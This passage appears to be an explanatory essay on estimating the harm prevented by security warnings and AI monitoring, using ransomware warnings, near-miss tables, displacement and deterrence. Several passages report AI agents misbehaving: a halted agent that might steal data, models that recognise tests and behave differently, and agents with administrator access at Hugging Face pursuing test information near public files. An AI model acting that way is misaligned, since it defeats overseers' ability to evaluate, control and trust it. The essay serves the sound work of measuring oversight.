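When researchers can't assign warnings at random, they can compare organisations that got one with similar organisations that didn't. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison to study what firms do after a ransomware attack. It compares the change in attacked firms with the change in similar firms that weren't attacked, a method called difference-in-differences. If the yearly attack rate fell from 6% to 3% in warned hospitals and from 6% to 5% in similar hospitals without warnings, the estimated effect of the warnings would be a reduction of two percentage points, which is the three-point fall in the first group minus the one-point fall in the second.

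The hard part is finding unwarned organisations that are similar to the warned ones. CISA warns a hospital because somebody has seen an intruder there, so an average unwarned hospital is in much less danger. A simple comparison might even make warnings appear to cause attacks. Hospitals that CISA tried to warn but couldn't reach would be a better match, but they may have worse security, which would make the warnings look more effective than they are.

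An interruption in warnings can also provide a comparison. Stern resigned in December 2025 after the government ordered him to move to another agency, and people familiar with the scheme told Cybersecurity Dive that it relied on his personal contacts. CISA says the work continues. It sent 2,131 warnings in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA's 2024 Review Highlights Major Efforts in Cybersecurity Industry Collaboration*. If that number later fell sharply, researchers with good data on losses could check whether losses rose most in the sectors that had received the most warnings. CISA's *Cybersecurity Insurance and Data Analysis Working Group Re-Envisioned* describes a plan for insurers to pool anonymised loss records, which Stanford researchers would help link to the security measures each organisation used. Those records would be far more useful for this comparison if they included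 the date of any warning.

Near-miss analysis starts from the attacks that defenders stopped and asks how close each one came. Here is an invented example with 20 intrusions:

| How far the intruder had got | Intrusions stopped | Chance of serious damage if left alone | Expected attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged in with a stolen password | 10 | 10% | 1.0 |
| Gained administrator rights | 6 | 50% | 3.0 |
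| Copied ransomware to other machines | 4 | 90% | 3.6 |

The defenders stopped 20 intrusions, an estimated 7.6 of which would otherwise have become damaging attacks. The chance that an intrusion would have caused damage should be estimated from earlier intrusions that reached the same stage and that nobody interrupted. There are few of those, so each chance needs a range. With ranges of 5–20%, 30–70% and 80–95% for the three stages, the estimate would be between 5.5 and 10 attacks prevented.

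Researchers can run the same AI agent again, which they can't do with a human attacker. Roh and colleagues did this in their decoy experiment, where the decoys prevented about 21 of one agent's 26 break-ins. Similarly, a developer whose monitor halts an internal agent could restore the agent's saved state in an isolated copy of the system and let it continue from there in a hundred separate runs. If the agent went on to steal data in 30 of those runs, the halt would have prevented about 0.3 thefts on average.

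The copy would have to be convincing, since models sometimes recognise tests and behave differently. It would also have to include whatever else the agent depended on. The July agents learned much of what they did from one another's messages, so an agent restarted alone might have achieved little.

### Attackers who go elsewhere, or never start

A warning that protects one organisation may lead the attacker to target another instead. This is called displacement, and it can make even a well-run trial overstate how many attacks the warnings prevented. In the earlier example, there were 20 attacks among the warned organisations and 50 among the others. Without any warnings, there might have been 35 in each group, and attackers who failed against a warned organisation might have moved on to an unwarned one. The trial would still show a difference of 30, even though the warnings hadn't changed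 the total of 70 attacks.

One way to detect displacement is to randomise whole regions or industries. If attacks on unwarned firms rise where many other firms got warnings, but not where none did, attackers are probably moving to unwarned firms. This needs a much larger trial, and attackers who work worldwide could still move to targets outside it.

Displacement isn't always complete. A criminal who loses three weeks of work on one network has less time for the next, and may have to settle for a less valuable victim. AI providers face displacement too. Fable's safeguards drove Zhipu's researchers to other models, so the safeguards held the project back only to the extent that those models were less capable.

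Deterrence, by contrast, makes the figures understate the harm prevented. People who never attempt an attack because they expect a monitor to catch them leave nothing in any log. A trial won't measure this effect either if attackers can't tell who is in which group, because the fear of getting caught protects both groups equally. Stern said CISA hoped to make ransomware unsustainable as a business. If the warnings were doing that, they would prevent attacks on organisations that CISA never contacted, and comparing warned organisations with unwarned ones would understate the benefit. Researchers would have to look at the total number of attacks over time instead, which also depends on police action, the price of stolen passwords and many other factors.

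### Catastrophes too rare to count

Many supporters of monitoring care most about preventing a catastrophe, but no trial can measure that benefit. If monitors cut the yearly chance of a catastrophic AI-run attack from 1% to 0.5%, they would prevent one such attack every 200 years on average. We would learn very little from a decade without a catastrophe, since there would be about a one in nine chance of that even if the true risk were 20% a year.

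The only way to estimate prevented harm is to estimate its parts separately and multiply them. If the yearly chance of an attack that does $100 billion of damage is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50, and monitoring would stop between 20% and 60% of such attacks, the expected benefit is between $20 million and $1.2 billion a year. Publishing only the middle of that range would hide a sixtyfold disagreement. Publishing the chance of an attack and the share stopped separately at least shows where better evidence would help. Staged attacks can narrow the estimate of the share stopped, although the worst attacks may be unlike anything the testers try.

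Near misses are the main evidence on how likely such an attack is. The July agents had administrator-level access at Hugging Face, and the company cut them off before they had tampered with any files that other people download. Investigators could list the steps that remained before a poisoned file reached the public and estimate how hard each would have been. The hardest step to quantify would be the agents' choice of goal. These agents were trying to get information about a test, and nobody knows how likely the next group to get that far is to pursue a worse goal.
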